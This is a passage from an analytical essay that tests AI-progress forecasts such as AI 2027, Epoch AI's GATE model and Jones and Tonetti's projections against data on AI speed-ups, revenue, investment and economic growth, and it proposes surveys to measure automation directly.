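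The November revision relies mainly on METR's assessment of Anthropic. Its authors calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, even though the quantities they graded were behind schedule. The scenario can therefore overestimate the pace of one kind of progress while underestimating another. In November they also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If the true speed-up is 1.2 instead of 1.7, much of the case for such early dates disappears.

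These revisions are evidence about what well-informed forecasters believe, but they are not outcomes. A forecast that has moved by more than a year within twelve months could move again. The November forecast also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has since said it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. If AI companies deliberately slow down, the forecasters' model of AI progress could still be right even if the milestone does not arrive in 2027.

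The experts Karger and colleagues surveyed disagreed mainly about AI's economic effects, so better forecasts of its abilities would not settle the economic question either.

### Revenue and investment

Todd prefers to measure progress by AI companies' revenue because it is hard to game. Customers usually pay only if a product is useful, and competition from free models probably keeps prices below what the product is worth to them. In August, the AI Futures Project began using revenue as another way to forecast automated coding.

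AI revenue can rise quickly while remaining small compared with the economy. By early 2026, revenue from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was running at over $2.5 billion a year. Potlogea and Ho estimate that workers worldwide are paid about $50 trillion a year in total. If AI work cost as much as the human work it replaced, taking over 1% of that work would bring in $500 billion a year. AI would probably cost less, so revenue is a better guide to growth in demand for AI than to the share of work it does.

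GATE, the model in which enough computing power automates any task, differs most from events on investment. Its default simulation puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion. Potlogea and Ho contrast this with the $500 billion planned for Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, which would be a fiftieth of GATE's figure even if OpenAI spent it all in one year.

However, the $25 trillion is what a planner who knows how automation will proceed would invest, so it does not forecast what companies will spend. The gap could mean that the model is wrong or that the world is investing too little. Potlogea and Ho take the result as some evidence of underinvestment, but acknowledge that investors may see flaws in the model, such as how it treats the cost of automating physical work.

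Epoch AI's optional frictions do not close the gap. Letting companies capture only part of the benefit from their research barely changes predicted investment for 2025, and adding investors' uncertainty still leaves it at about $16 trillion. Potlogea and Ho suggest that investors may also fear future regulation and taxes, or expect the future to resemble the past, but they can't identify the main cause.

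### Growth in output

In GATE's default simulation, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027, a figure Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. The IMF forecast 3.4% for 2027 in July, and the OECD forecast 3.3% in December. Those are forecasts too, but they are so far from GATE's figure that a few quarters of data would be enough to tell which is closer.

If growth is about 3% in 2027, that will refute the default simulation as a forecast, but not everything in the model. The simulated 23% growth results from far more investment than actually occurred. If effective compute grows tenfold every two years, then a fiftieth as much investment, and therefore a fiftieth as much effective compute throughout, would delay each stage of automation by about 3.4 years. The growth GATE shows for 2027 would then come around 2030 or 2031. A fairer test would put actual investment into the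 model and compare its predictions with events.

GATE also counts a task as automated once AI can do it, whether or not firms use AI for it. If AI could do 30% of tasks in 2027 but firms used it for only 3%, GATE's automation forecast would be right and its output forecast would be wrong. Slow adoption would show that the model needs a lag between when AI can do a task and when firms use it for that task, not that AI lacked the abilities GATE predicted.

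Most other forecasts are too similar for early data on output to show which is more accurate. Suppose growth varies randomly by about 1 percentage point from year to year, and a difference counts as clear evidence only if it is at least twice the uncertainty in the average. Telling two forecasts apart then takes (2 ÷ the difference in yearly growth, in percentage points)² years.

| Forecasts compared | Difference in yearly growth (points) | Years of data needed |
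|---|---|---|
| GATE's 23% and the OECD's 3.3% for 2027 | 20 | 1 or less |
| Jones and Tonetti's faster projection, starting at 4.2%, and the 2% trend | 2.2 | 1 or less |
| Aghion and Bunel's 0.68 points and Acemoglu's 0.07 | 0.61 | 11 |
| Jones and Tonetti's slower projection and the 2% trend | 0.36 on average until 2060 | 31 |

These figures are optimistic. They are correct only if economists know how fast the economy would have grown without AI, and if a good year is as likely to be followed by a bad year as by another good one. Booms and recessions make a year's growth more likely to resemble the previous year's, so the true waits are longer.

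Jones and Tonetti's faster projection, in which the whole economy automates at the pace of the computer industry, already looks too fast. The Stanford researchers who track signs of explosive growth found that growth in US output, labour productivity and total factor productivity was neutral up to mid-2026. The slower projection predicts almost nothing unusual yet, so today's growth can't show whether explosive growth will eventually follow.

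Acemoglu's forecast is equally hard to test, because ordinary variation could easily hide even the 0.25 to 0.5 points in The Economist's generous calculation.

Building data centres also adds to GDP before AI makes anyone more productive, but how much it adds to a country's GDP depends on where the equipment is made. If an American company spends $100 billion on a data centre, including $60 billion on imported chips, the project directly adds $40 billion to US GDP. The other $60 billion counts as output in the countries that made the chips. Counting US investment without subtracting imports would therefore overstate AI's contribution to US growth.

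Measuring automation directly would test the competing models sooner. At Jones and Tonetti's historical rate of 1.7% a year, machines would take over about 5% of the remaining human tasks in three years. At the pace required by GATE's default simulation, they would take over about 30%. A yearly survey of a fixed list of tasks could detect that difference well before 2030, provided it recorded both which tasks AI can do at a competitive cost and which ones firms use it for.
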